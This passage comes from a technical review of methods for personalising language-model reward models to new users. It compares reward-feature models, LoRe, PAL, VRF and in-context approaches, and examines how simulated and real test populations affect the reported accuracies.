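Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested a model on new people in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They trained on half of the raters, tested on the other half, and repeated this with five random splits. They measured how much the loss on new raters fell when the model received information about them. Unlike accuracy, this measure can reflect a difference like the one between 55% and 75% in the age example.

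Five of their six datasets included traits. Traits helped substantially on only one, a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. They helped minimally on a sample from the toxicity collection that *Jury Learning* and Fleisig's team had used, which had 18 traits for each of 864 raters. The model learned from only half of those raters, a small number for detecting weak group differences, so a larger sample might show some benefit. Still, the results together suggest that traits are much less useful for predicting new people's answers than scores on known annotators imply, except when opinion on the topic follows group lines. Knowing Eli's politics might help a model predict which answer about tax policy he prefers, but probably not which answer about removing wine stains.

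### From rating texts to choosing between chatbot answers

In most of these tasks, people rate one text at a time, while a reward model has to predict which of two answers a person will choose. People use rating scales differently. If Ana rates nearly everything 4 and Dita rates nearly everything 2, a model given their IDs can predict both people's ratings well without any information about their tastes. In a comparison, this habit cancels out because the same person judges both answers. Personal information may therefore help less with comparisons than with ratings. Deng and colleagues' results for known annotators fit this, since embeddings added 13 points on the task with a five-point sentiment scale but only 4 on the task of comparing funny texts. This is weak evidence, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

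The difference could also make traits more useful for prediction. Age might be a poor predictor of whether someone finds an email polite but a better one of how long they want an answer to be. Testing this requires both people's traits and their judgments of chatbot answers, which PRISM has. Its 1,500 participants from 75 countries described themselves and their priorities, then rated answers from 21 language models. Sorensen's team included PRISM as their sixth dataset, with 20 traits, but the roughly 8,000 choices they used were too few for a clear result.

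Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined whether people's stated priorities match the answers they reward. Before chatting, PRISM participants rated from 0 to 100 how important it was for a language model to be factual, creative, safe and so on. People who put a high priority on a quality later tended to give higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong in it. But they didn't favor answers that scored higher on text measures designed to capture the same quality, and their priorities didn't predict how much they cared about length.

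Nearly everybody wants the same things in the abstract. The average importance was 90 for helpfulness and 89 for factual accuracy, so asking about these values does little to distinguish Eli from Ana. More concrete statements were more useful. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback, even in earlier conversations, gave less weight to length when rating. This suggests asking new users whether they like short answers, but a question at sign-up might work less well, since the study tested feedback that people wrote after using a chatbot.

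Overall, personal information of any kind improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger pooled model improved it by 1.11 points. A developer who wants to serve new people better would probably gain more by improving the pooled model first.

An experiment with real conversations suggests the same. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was an unmodified Llama model, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. The team had fine-tuned the third on the pooled PRISM preferences and the fourth on the same data with a representation of each participant, using the training method from Li and colleagues. Some descriptions contained only traits such as age, gender and employment status. Others also summarized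 the person's preferences, which made little difference.

Participants preferred the pooled model to the one with a description in its prompt, and the personalised model was only slightly better than the pooled one. The pooled model had training that the prompted one lacked, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the value of traits. But only the pooled model could serve a new person equally well without any information about them.

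Kirk and colleagues also point out that a pooled model can pick up some personal preferences from the prompt, because people with different tastes tend to ask different questions. Someone who types "quick fix for wine on shirt?" probably wants a short answer. User-blind models still have a ceiling, but when people write their own prompts, it depends on how much the people who would write a given prompt agree with one another. They may agree more than the general public does.

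A person's other writing can predict their judgments better than their traits can. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) tested how well different types of self-disclosure by Reddit users predicted their verdicts on questions of social norms. Demographic facts were the most useful type, but five of the person's own earlier comments, chosen for similarity to the new case, gave better predictions.

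## Adapting the model to a new person from a few comparisons

Age and country do little to help predict which answers a new person will like. The person's own choices help more, but ten of them are too few to fit the billions of parameters in a reward model. Most methods therefore learn nearly everything from the known raters and fit only a few numbers for each new person.

### Shared features and personal weights

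The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues is one of the simplest versions. It scores a response for person $h$ as

$$r_h(x,y)=w_{h,1}\,\phi_1(x,y)+\dots+w_{h,d}\,\phi_d(x,y)$$

where $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$ are the shared features and $w_{h,1},\dots,w_{h,d}$ are the personal weights. The method has four steps:

1. Replace the final layer of a language model with one that outputs $d$ numbers, the features, and give each rater $d$ weights.
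2. Train on the raters' comparisons. For each one, compute that rater's scores for the two responses, put the gap into the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjust the features and the rater's weights so that the actual choice becomes more probable.
3. Freeze the features.
4. When a new person has labelled some comparisons, fit $d$ new weights to those labels with the same loss.

(The paper's formula for the loss leaves out the function $\sigma$. This must be a slip, since a negative gap has no logarithm.)

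Nobody specifies the model's features, and the raters don't have to explain their choices. Length can become a feature just because it helps predict both Ana's and Dita's choices.

With the features frozen, step 4 is ordinary logistic regression. The loss is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local solution. In most of the team's tests, this step fitted 32 weights, compared with the 2 billion parameters of the underlying language model, Google's Gemma 1.1. The heavy training can therefore run in a data centre, and the fitting can run on a much smaller computer.

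The developer has to choose $d$. A model with too few features can't capture how the raters differ, but if there are as many features as raters, each feature could become a reward model for one rater. Eli's score would then combine other people's idiosyncratic preferences.

### An example with three comparisons

Suppose training has produced two features, length and friendliness, and Eli labels three comparisons. The last two columns show the features of the answer he chose minus those of the answer he turned down.

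| Question | Eli's choice | Length | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine stain | One sentence, over a six-step guide with a sympathetic opening | −2 | −1 |
| Train tickets | The friendlier of two equally long answers | 0 | +1 |
| Birthday present | A slightly longer but much friendlier answer | +1 | +2 |

Both weights start at zero, so the model gives each of Eli's choices a probability of 0.5. Each comparison pushes the weights in the direction of its row in the table. As in the first section, the size of the push equals the probability the model gave the answer Eli didn't choose. With a step size of 1, the first step adds half of each row, and the weights become −0.5 for length and 1 for friendliness.

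The model now gives the choices about tickets and the present probabilities of 0.73 and 0.82. The wine choice is still at 0.5, because the short answer's brevity raises its score as much as its less friendly tone lowers it. That comparison therefore has the most influence on the second step, which moves the weights to −1.32 and 1.13. After this step, all three choices have probabilities above 0.7.

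If Eli chooses consistently, the comparisons also limit what his weights can be. Suppose one unit of brevity is worth 1 to him. His choice about the tickets shows that a unit of friendliness is worth more than 0, his choice about the wine stain shows that it is worth less than 2, and his choice about the present shows that it is worth more than ½. We still don't know whether it is worth more than 1, so a good next pair would have one answer that is one unit longer and one unit friendlier than the other. The fitted model gives a probability of 0.45 that he would choose that answer. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, which proposes the same kind of model, uses active learning to look for such informative comparisons.

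Once some set of weights predicts every label correctly, doubling the weights always raises the probabilities the model gives those labels, so more training steps push it towards certainty from only three choices. To prevent this, a developer has to penalise large weights or stop early. Barreto's team ran a fixed number of updates, about 384 per new person.

### When adaptation must fail

Adaptation can change how much each feature counts, but it can't add a feature. Training needs only enough features to reproduce the raters' scores. If the features contain nothing more, the model can represent Eli only if his score is a weighted sum of theirs:

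$$r_{\text{Eli}}=a_1r_1+a_2r_2+\dots+a_mr_m$$

The multipliers $a_i$ can be negative. (Any part of a score that is the same for all responses to a prompt makes no difference.)

This is why the model can't learn that Eli dislikes brand names if no rater cares about them. No weighted sum of the raters' scores depends on brand names, so when two answers differ only in whether they use them, the model predicts 0.5, even after a hundred consistent labels from Eli.

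The model can sometimes represent a new person who doesn't share a taste that all the raters have. Suppose Ana's score is length plus friendliness and Dita's is friendliness minus length, so they value friendliness equally. Adding their scores cancels length and leaves twice the friendliness, and multiplying the sum by −½ gives the score of someone who dislikes friendly answers. The model can represent this person because Ana and Dita disagree about length.

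Agreement does cause failure when all the raters trade off two qualities in the same way. If every rater weighs length and friendliness equally, a single feature, their sum, explains all the choices. The model can then represent people who like long, friendly answers and people who like short, unfriendly ones, but not Eli, who wants short, friendly ones. So the method fails on any quality that no rater weighs, or that every rater weighs in the same proportion to another quality, unless the features happen to contain more than training required.

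### Tests on 500 simulated newcomers

To control how much people disagreed, Barreto's team relabelled UltraFeedback with simulated people. They computed 13 properties of each response:

- its length, average sentence length and average word length
- its shares of vowels, punctuation and alliteration
- its shares of adjectives, adverbs, verbs and nouns
- how many of its words were synonyms of, antonyms of, or identical to words in the prompt

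Each simulated person either liked or disliked each property, so 8,192 different people were possible. Each person always chose the response with the higher total. The model received only the choices and had to learn its own features.

The standard experiment had 60 raters, each with a 70% chance of liking any given property. The training set contained 60,829 comparisons, and the model trained on about 3,200 labels from each rater, far more than most real raters give. The team then adapted the model to 500 new people and tested it on 985 other comparisons. A user-blind model was right 62.6% of the time. The table gives the results for the reward-feature model with 32 features.

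| Labels from each new person | Accuracy (99% interval) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 ± 2.2% |
| 3 | 57.5 ± 1.1% |
| 5 | 58.9 ± 0.6% |
| 10 | 70.5 ± 1.8% |
| 30 | 76.6 ± 7.9% |
| 50 | 77.7 ± 3.3% |
| 70 | 78.4 ± 2.2% |
| 90 | 79.0 ± 1.7% |

The adapted model did much better than the user-blind one with ten labels, but worse with five or fewer. A chatbot that switched to personal weights after a user's first comparison would therefore serve that user worse for a while. The jump of almost 12 points between five and ten labels is surprising, and the paper doesn't explain it. The gain from ten to 30 labels is uncertain because results varied a lot across the five runs with 30.

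Training on more raters improved accuracy on new people. But as the number of raters grew from 20 to 100, the error on those raters tended to rise, since the same features had to fit more people.

Disagreement reduced the user-blind model's accuracy much more than the reward-feature model's, which fell very little as disagreement grew, provided the model had at least 32 features. If people are as likely to dislike each property as to like it, every set of tastes is as common as its exact opposite. Half the population then prefers each response in a pair, so no user-blind model can beat 50% accuracy. In another experiment, the new people had a different mix of tastes from the raters. Both models did worse, but the user-blind model's accuracy fell further.

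The adapted scores were also useful for choosing answers. Two newer Gemma models wrote 20 responses each to every test prompt, and both reward models chose the response they scored highest for each simulated person. That person's formula gave the adapted model's choice the higher score more often, and the adapted model's lead grew when there were more responses to choose from.

These conditions are favorable. Sixty random raters who all care about all 13 properties almost certainly cover every combination a new person could have, so nobody in the test resembled Eli with his brand names. The simulated people were also always consistent.

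### Does the model need to know who the raters were?

If an ordinary user-blind model had the right features, a developer could adapt it without rater IDs. To test this, the team froze all of the trained model except its final layer, then refitted that layer to each new person's ten labels. Accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as the 62.6% without adaptation.

The team concludes that user-blind training doesn't capture the features on which people differ. This is plausible, because such training gains little from representing tastes that cancel out across raters. But part of the difference may be because the user-blind method had to fit 1,024 weights to ten labels, while the reward-feature model had to fit only 32.

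Fitting even more parameters lowered accuracy. Training a small neural network together with the new people's weights gave 55.4% accuracy with three layers and 52.4% with five. With 100 labels per person, these figures rose only to 57.1% and 56.2%.

The last set of experiments used existing reward models in place of people. Other developers had trained these models on human preferences, so the models' preferences didn't come from a known formula. The experiments used eight models with UltraFeedback and ten with a dataset called PersonalLLM. In each round, one model served as the new person, with 50 adaptation labels, and the rest served as the raters. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the user-blind model and final-layer tuning.

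Before this test, Barreto's team removed all comparisons on which two or fewer of the eight reward models disagreed with the majority. The remaining comparisons split the models five to three or four to four, so a single user-blind model could predict at most 62.5% of their choices correctly. Personalisation would help less on ordinary data, which contains many easy comparisons. The team expects a larger advantage with real people, because each reward model already averages over many raters. They may be right, but people, unlike reward models, sometimes change their answer to the same comparison, which could reduce the advantage.

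### Restricting the weights

*LoRe* uses the same weighted sum, except that the personal weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Each feature is then a complete reward function, and each person's reward function is a mixture of these. In training, *LoRe* averages the loss over each rater's labels before adding up the losses across raters, so raters who gave more labels don't count more. For a new person, it keeps the functions fixed and finds the mixture that best fits the adaptation set.

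The restriction helps when labels are scarce, because the weights can't grow without limit as they could in Eli's example. But it also rules out the negative multipliers that let the reward-feature model reverse a shared taste. If every function in the mixture favors friendly answers, so does every person the model can represent. When all the raters like friendliness, training is unlikely to produce a function that penalizes it, so the raters' agreement alone can leave this model unable to represent a new person who dislikes it.

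Chen and colleagues place people and responses on a map instead. Their method, PAL, learns a few prototype people, each with an ideal point on the map, and puts every real person at a weighted average of those points. The closer a response is to a person's point, the more the model predicts they will like it. In a second version, the prototypes' preferences change with the prompt. Adapting to a new person means fitting one weight per prototype, again with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Barreto and colleagues note that PAL can't represent anyone whose ideal point lies outside the area that the prototypes enclose.

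Within that area, a few labels can be enough to predict a new person's preferences almost as accurately as a known rater's. Chen's team tested PAL on Reddit summaries relabelled so that each person preferred either longer or shorter ones, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues. With two prototypes and ten labels from each new person, PAL was 91.6% accurate for new people and 92.8% for known ones. Li and colleagues' method scored 55.3% on new people, but it gives them a generic profile and doesn't learn from their labels. The difference therefore mostly shows how much ten labels help when there are only two kinds of people.

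### Replacing the fitting with an encoder

Variational preference learning adapts to a new person without further training. It uses an encoder, a second network trained to turn a person's labelled comparisons into a short list of numbers that describes their taste. The reward model takes this list as an extra input. During training, the method adds random noise to the list, which encourages the reward model to give sensible scores for people whose tastes fall between those of the raters.

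Barreto's team compared variational preference learning with the reward-feature model on the former's own published test. Its four simulated raters each judge responses by only one criterion (helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following), using GPT-4's ratings. Each method received two to eight labels from a rater before making predictions. The reward-feature model scored 61.61% and variational preference learning 61.49%, which is a tie given that the two test procedures differed slightly. The same four raters had supplied the training data, so these scores measure accuracy only for known raters.

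*LoRe* tested variational preference learning on new people and found that its accuracy hardly improved when those people supplied more labels, and the encoder's description of a person barely changed. This can happen when the encoder describes everyone in much the same way and the reward model learns to ignore the description.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, from April 2026, combines an encoder with mixtures like those in *LoRe*. Its method, VRF, estimates the person's taste from each comparison, with a variance, and gives more weight to estimates with lower variance. If one comparison gives an estimate of −1 with a variance of 1, and another gives +1 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is −0.6 with a variance of 0.8.

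The variance falls even though the two comparisons contradict each other, because the formula uses only the precision of each estimate. The contradiction affects the next stage, where the model compares the person with several shared preference styles and gives the closest ones the most weight. Contradictory comparisons put the estimate in the middle, which spreads the weight over several styles. If those styles disagree about a pair of responses, the model moves its prediction towards 0.5. For example, suppose two styles have equal weight, and one scores the first response 3 higher than the second while the other scores it 1 lower. The average lead of 1 would normally give a probability of 0.73, but VRF predicts 0.65.

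An encoder is also fast. Once the language model has processed the comparisons, VRF computes a person's weights in 0.6 milliseconds. The methods that fit weights step by step took 83 to 114 milliseconds in the same test.

Both papers report accuracy on new simulated people from PersonalLLM, most of whom closely follow one of ten reward models, but they disagree about which methods work:

| Method | Accuracy reported by *LoRe* | Accuracy reported by the VRF team |
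|---|---|---|
| User-blind model | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 89.3% |
| *LoRe* | 93.3% | 88.6% |
| VRF | not tested | 95.1% |

*LoRe* scores 7 points above the user-blind model in its own paper but 2 points below it in the VRF paper. The *LoRe* team trained only a final layer on top of a strong existing reward model, while the VRF team retrained all of a much smaller model. Each team may also have tuned its own method more carefully than the other's. These scores are a weak basis for choosing between the methods until someone who invented neither compares them.

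### Learning where to start

Eli's weights started at zero in the worked example. Meta Reward Modeling (Cai et al., 2026) learns a better starting point by simulating adaptation during training. For each rater, it moves the shared starting weights one step to fit a tenth of that rater's labels, then measures the loss on the other nine-tenths. It then adjusts the starting weights and the features to reduce that loss. To adapt to a new person, it takes one or a few steps from the learned starting point to fit that person's labels.

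The starting weights matter only because adaptation stops early. If the features are fixed and no set of weights can predict the labels perfectly, logistic regression run to convergence reaches the same answer from any starting point. After one step, the weights are still close to where they started, so someone with very few labels gets predictions close to those for a typical rater. This might prevent the poor results that the reward-feature model had with one to five labels.

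A typical starting point works best for typical people, so Cai's team also gives more weight in training to raters whom the model still predicts badly after adapting. A rater counts at 73% of full weight if their loss is 0.5 above a threshold, and at 27% if it is 0.5 below. The team trained on two raters at a time, so the extra weight went to whichever of the two the model predicted worse. For new participants in PRISM, removing the learned starting point lowered accuracy from 64.9% to 63.1%, while removing the extra weight lowered it by 0.4 percentage points.

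### Putting the comparisons in a prompt

A language model could in principle adapt without any special training. A developer would put Eli's labelled comparisons in the prompt and ask which of two new answers Eli would prefer. This could work even for preferences about brand names, because a language model can recognize brand names whether or not any rater cared about them.

Barreto's team tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading models of 2024. Given ten labelled examples from one of the simulated newcomers, both models predicted that person's other choices no better than chance. The team suspected that the models were ignoring the examples and applying their own standard of quality, which has little to do with vowels or alliteration. A second test, with a simulated person who always chose the response that GPT-4 had rated more helpful, supported this. Gemini was right 63.4%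 of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o was right 63.9% of the time with ten.

The prompt's wording may have contributed. It called for "an impartial judge" who would be "as objective as possible", and left out that all the examples came from one person whose taste the model should predict. A model that ignored that taste was arguably following its instructions.

Training a model to use such examples doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models (0.5 and 1 billion parameters) to read a person's earlier comparisons before scoring a new pair. They then swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the examples, so that the examples described someone with the opposite taste. On average, 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

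The models did use the examples in training. On one dataset, including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. Wang's team suggests that the models had learned shortcuts, such as recognising a person by the questions they had asked, which can make a model look personalised in training even if it hasn't learned people's preferences.

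Their remedy, published in September 2026, is a form of test-time training, in which a few of the model's own parameters change for each person. Let $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ be the lists of numbers inside one layer of the model after it has read the chosen and rejected responses in comparison $i$, and let $k$ be the list for a new response. Ignoring the effects of other layers, the new response's score changes in proportion to

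$$\sum_i \left(k_i^+-k_i^-\right)\cdot k$$

A response's score rises if it resembles what the person chose and falls if it resembles what they rejected. The model makes this adjustment as it processes the comparisons, without separate fitting. These lists are much longer than a set of 32 features, so they may capture brand names even if no rater cared about them. It is an open question whether a handful of labels would be enough to identify a new person's preference about brands.

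Swapping the labels now reversed 78% of the correct predictions. It didn't reverse all of them because only the personal part of the score changes sign, while the model's starting score stays the same. Accuracy on new comparisons rose to 75% on the dataset where reading examples had given 53%. On the four-rater test that Barreto's team used, the smaller model scored 64.0%, compared with 60.5% for reading examples.

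Another remedy is to have the model describe the person in words before judging the responses. *P-GenRM* trains a language model to turn someone's past choices into a short description and a list of weighted criteria, and then to grade both responses by those criteria. The model can repeat this several times and average the grades. To draw on similar people, *P-GenRM* also sorts its users' descriptions into 50 groups, called user prototypes. The model assigns a new person to the nearest group, grades the responses again on behalf of the most similar members, and gives their average grade the same weight as the person's own.

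Borrowing works only as a supplement. On choices from Chatbot Arena, *P-GenRM* was right 72.7% of the time with one set of criteria, and 75.9% with 16 sets for the person and eight from similar people. With similar people alone it managed 66.9%. (The standard errors are nearly 2 points.)

Describing the person first also helps models that have had no special training. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, correctly predicted 64.5% of the Chatbot Arena choices with a plain prompt and 69.1% when it first wrote a description and criteria. On PRISM its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 63.9%, although some of that gain may come from preferences that participants had stated outright. For Llama 3.1 70B on Chatbot Arena, just adding past comparisons to the prompt raised accuracy from 57.0% to 58.7%, while writing a description first raised it to 65.6%.

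Real people often agree about which answer is better, so a model can beat chance on their choices without any information about them. That was impossible with the tastes Barreto's team invented, so these scores don't mean that o3 is better than GPT-4o at inferring individual tastes. The gains of about 5 and 8 points are better evidence that o3 used the personal information. Much stronger models released since then may gain more. But a reward model given no information about the users, built on Llama 3.1 70B and trained on other choices from the same sources, scored 71.1% on Chatbot Arena, slightly more than o3 scored with a description of each person.

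## Choosing test people: simulated users, the same pool, and outsiders

VRF, one of the encoder methods from the last section, correctly predicts 95% of new people's choices in one test and 62% in another. The new people in the first test were simulated, while those in the second were real participants in PRISM. A team that needs people to stand in for Eli has four main options. From the least informative to the most, they are:

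1. simulated users made by the same rule as the simulated raters
2. real people from the same recruitment as the raters
3. real people from a later wave of recruitment
4. real people from another country or another platform

A good score on simulated users may show only that the model has worked out the rule, while a good score on people from another country shows that it learned something from its raters that also holds for people quite unlike them. Most published scores for new people come from the top half of the list.

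### How benchmarks simulate people

The simplest benchmarks are UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, which were derived from UltraFeedback in the work on variational preference learning. UF-P-4 is the four-rater test from the last section, in which each simulated person chooses between responses using only one of GPT-4's ratings. UF-P-2 has two people, one who cares about helpfulness and one about honesty. Anyone "new" in these benchmarks must be an exact copy of someone in the training data, because the rule can't produce other tastes, such as Eli's dislike of brand names.

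PersonalLLM allows more variety. It has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, and ten reward models have scored every response. A simulated person $h$ scores a response by taking a weighted average of those ten scores:

$$s_h(x,y)=w_{h,1}\,r_1(x,y)+\dots+w_{h,10}\,r_{10}(x,y)$$

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how even the shares are. *LoRe* calls the population "very diverse" when $\alpha$ is 0.001, "moderately diverse" at 0.01 and "near uniform" at 0.1.

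These names are misleading. The expected sum of a person's squared weights is $(1+\alpha)/(1+10\alpha)$, and the largest weight is at least as big as that sum. The largest weight therefore averages at least 0.99 in the "very diverse" population, 0.92 in the "moderately diverse" one and 0.55 in the "near uniform" one. If the weights were uniform, each would be 0.1. The "very diverse" population consists of little more than ten types of people, each of whom copies one reward model.

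*LoRe* drew 1,000 raters and 1,000 new users from each population. In the "very diverse" population, about 100 raters copied each of ten reward models, so a typical new user was almost identical to about 100 people in the training data. Each new user supplied nine comparisons, but four well-chosen ones could be enough to tell the ten types apart, because the simulated people never change their minds and four yes-or-no answers can form 16 patterns.

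The comparisons are also easy. For each person and prompt, the benchmark keeps only the responses with the highest and lowest scores, which tend to be far apart, whereas real people often have to choose between two decent answers. Even a user-blind model was right 86% of the time in the "very diverse" population.

*LoRe* has a further advantage in this test because its model represents each person as a weighted average of shared reward functions, the same formula that generated the simulated people. Its accuracy was 94.3% for known users and 93.3% for new ones. This shows that the method can recover the formula from limited data, which is worth checking before trying it on real people, but not that real tastes follow the formula.

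Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports that the method from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* scored 94.4% for known users in the "very diverse" population and 81.1% for new ones. Some of the loss may come from new users having nine labels instead of 45, but a method that loses 13 points on near copies of its raters is unlikely to do well with Eli. A team can also make a simulated test harder by changing the rule between training and testing. Barreto's team did this by giving the new people a different mix of tastes.

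*Personalized RewardBench* uses real people's questions but simulates their preferences. The questions and user histories come from an existing dataset, but the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers to each question, one to cover a list of points that mattered to the user and the other to avoid them. The benchmark counts the first answer as the user's preference, although the user never chose between the two. Annotators also rated the first answers higher for general helpfulness, at about 4.9 out of 5 compared with 4.3 to 4.6. This may partly explain why the best model reached 75.9% in one subject area without any information about the user.

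### How a simulation can remove the participation gap

Yuan and colleagues compared real and artificial differences between people by dividing the same collection of handwritten digits among clients in two ways. In the natural version, each client held one writer's digits. In the artificial version, each client held a random mix of digits, so one might have mostly 3s and another mostly 7s. The mixes came from a Dirichlet distribution, like the weights in PersonalLLM.

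With natural clients, the model did clearly worse on new writers. This participation gap almost disappeared with artificial clients, even though they differed more in which digits they held. The team also found almost no gap when it divided two collections of photographs by label.

Their explanation starts from a formula for the gap. For a model that treats everyone alike,

$$\text{participation gap}=\int \ell(\xi)\,\big[p(\xi)-\hat p(\xi)\big]\,d\xi$$

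where $\ell(\xi)$ is the loss on an example $\xi$, $p(\xi)$ is how common that example is in the whole population, and $\hat p(\xi)$ is how common it is among the clients in training, taken together. The gap disappears when the training clients jointly look like the population. In the artificial version this happens quickly, because each client's 3s are a random sample of everyone's 3s, so a few clients already cover most ways of writing the digit. A natural client adds only one person's handwriting, so it takes many more of them.

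To test this explanation, the team built artificial clients that each had a consistent style. They used a neural network to group similar-looking images of each digit, then matched the groups across digits, so that a client with slanted 3s would also tend to have slanted 7s. Each client's images were about as varied as one writer's digits, and less varied than the random mixes. When the team divided the two collections of photographs in the same way, the participation gap returned.

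PersonalLLM resembles the version with random mixes of digits. Among 1,000 simulated raters, the share who copy a given reward model will usually be within two percentage points of the expected 10%, so the raters represent the population almost perfectly. If real tastes are more like handwriting, with something individual about each person, 1,000 raters would represent the population less well. Yuan's results come from images, so they can't settle whether preferences are like this, but they show that a simulation can have large differences between people and still have almost no participation gap.

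### A method that worked on simulated newcomers

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of personalising a reward model on three datasets. The first is a version of PersonalLLM that simulates the known users with eight reward models. The second, P-SOUPS, simulates users with opposite preferences about expertise, level of detail and style. The third contains real choices by the five most active labelers of Reddit summaries.

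The team first measured how often each person agreed with the majority, which ranged from 51% to 59% in P-SOUPS, 33% to 93% in PersonalLLM and 81% to 87% for the Reddit labelers. Personalisation therefore had much less room to improve predictions for the Reddit labelers, and nearly all the methods predicted their choices about equally well.

The test on new users used only PersonalLLM, with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each user. Group preference optimization (GPO), which trains a small network to predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones, performed clearly best. It came close to the accuracy of separate reward models trained on about 100,000 comparisons per person. Giving a new user the reward model of the most similar known user was only slightly better than using a user-blind model. This suggests that the new users were not close copies of the known ones, which would make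 the test harder than *LoRe*'s.

On P-SOUPS, however, GPO failed to learn even the known users' preferences, and more training data didn't help. So whether GPO worked depended on the rule used to generate the simulated users.

GPO's advantage also disappeared when Cai and colleagues tested it on real people. For new Reddit labelers who supplied 50 comparisons each, GPO was 68.6% accurate and a user-blind model was 68.2% accurate. For new PRISM participants, both were 64.2% accurate.

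### Real people from the same pool

Studies that test on real people usually draw them from PRISM, which covers many people, or from the Reddit summaries, which have many labels per person. The version of PRISM that Cai's team used has 1,287 people with about six conversations each. The Reddit set has 40 people with about 3,750 labels each, after excluding everyone with fewer than 50 labels.

Three teams have randomly split the people in both datasets into known and new groups. The new people supply an adaptation set, so the personalised models' accuracies on them are measured after adaptation. The table lists each team's own method next to its user-blind model.

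| Data | Team | Known + new people | Labels per known / new person | User-blind, seen / unseen | Personalised, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | *LoRe* | 643 + 643 | 3.8 / 3.9 | 64.0% / 61.0% | 71.0% / 71.0% |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 1,287 in all | From about three conversations | 64.3% / 64.2% | 64.8% / 64.9% |
| PRISM | VRF team | 623 + 623 | 9.1 / 9.6 | 60.0% / 60.2% | 62.1% / 61.6% |
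| Reddit | *LoRe* | 20 + 20 | 150 / 50 | 63.2% / 64.3% | 66.2% / 66.7% |
| Reddit | Cai and colleagues | 20 + 20 | 150 / 50 | 68.1% / 68.2% | 69.0% / 69.5% |
| Reddit | VRF team | 20 + 20 | 150 / 50 | 61.5% / 60.4% | 63.3% / 62.4% |

(The standard deviations over repeated splits or runs are between 0.4 and 1.3 points. Cai's team got slightly higher scores by starting from a newer reward model, but the table shows the version that starts from the same one as its user-blind model.)

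In the results from Cai's team and the VRF team, adaptation helps new people by only 0.7 to 2 points, but VRF beat a user-blind model by 4.6 points on the "very diverse" simulated newcomers. The contrast is greater when measured as the share of errors removed. VRF removed about half of the user-blind model's errors on the simulated newcomers but only about 4% on new PRISM participants.

*LoRe*'s result on PRISM is the exception. The paper reports a gain of 10 points from about four labels per person, but neither of the other teams reproduced it. When Cai's team ran *LoRe* on PRISM, it scored 63.1% for new people, a point below the user-blind model. When the VRF team ran it on a smaller language model, it scored 59.7%, half a point below. The results for PAL, the method with prototype people, vary just as much between papers. Its seen and unseen accuracies on PRISM were 70.8% and 59.0% in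 the *LoRe* paper, a gap of almost 12 points, but 61.7% and 61.4% in Cai's, which is practically no gap. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to expect gains of one or two points.

About half of the user-blind model's 3-point gap in the first row had nothing to do with who took part in training. A ready-made reward model that had trained on neither group scored 58.8% on the known people and 57.3% on the new ones, a gap of 1.5 points. In Cai's version, the ready-made model scored 59.5% on both groups, and the user-blind model's gap was 0.1 points. Including a model that has trained on neither group is an easy way to check whether one group is harder to predict.

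Most of the other gaps in the table are close to zero. As with InstructGPT, this is weak evidence that the models understand new people. Cai's team interprets the small gaps and the small gains over the user-blind model as a sign that existing methods extract little personal information from so few labels.

#### Many people or many labels

PRISM's many people make up for its few labels when the aim is to estimate an average score. Suppose again that true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Testing on 643 people with nine comparisons each uses fewer than 6,000 labels and gives a standard error of about 0.7 points. With 20 Reddit labelers and 1,900 comparisons each, the standard error is about 1.3 points, despite using 38,000 labels. Repeating the split 20 times, as *LoRe* and Cai's team did, averages out the chance effects of any one split but reuses the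 same 40 labelers.

Finding out whose choices a model predicts badly takes many labels from each person, which PRISM doesn't have. Cai's team reports that its method was right only 37.9% of the time for the tenth of new PRISM participants it predicted worst, and that other methods did worse. That score may reflect chance rather than a group of people whose tastes the model gets backwards. If a model were right 65% of the time for every person, and each person had nine test comparisons, the lowest tenth would still score about 37%. A few thousand labels from one Reddit labeler could show whether the model really fails that person.

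The Reddit labelers have a different weakness as test people. OpenAI's researchers had trained them to agree with the researchers' judgments, and the five busiest mostly agree with one another. Good results on 20 new labelers from this group therefore show only that a method works for people with the same training.

### People from a second wave

When a team splits one pool at random, the known and new people have the same mix of backgrounds, and the same kinds of people are missing from both groups. PRISM's participants come from many countries, but 58% gave a location in North America or northern Europe, and 6% gave one in Africa. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, July 2026) reports these percentages and contains some of the best evidence on what happens when recruitment changes.

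The study used PRISM and the English-language part of Community Alignment, in which about 770 people from India and the United States chose the best of four responses. For each dataset, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter user-blind model 25 times, each time on a different subset of the people. Each person was in the training data for 20 of these runs and left out of the other five.

The team then calculated a memorisation score for each comparison. This is the average probability the model gave to the person's actual choice in the 20 runs that included that person, minus the average in the five runs that didn't. If the model gave one of Dita's choices an average probability of 0.9 when she was in the training data and 0.4 when she wasn't, the score would be 0.5.

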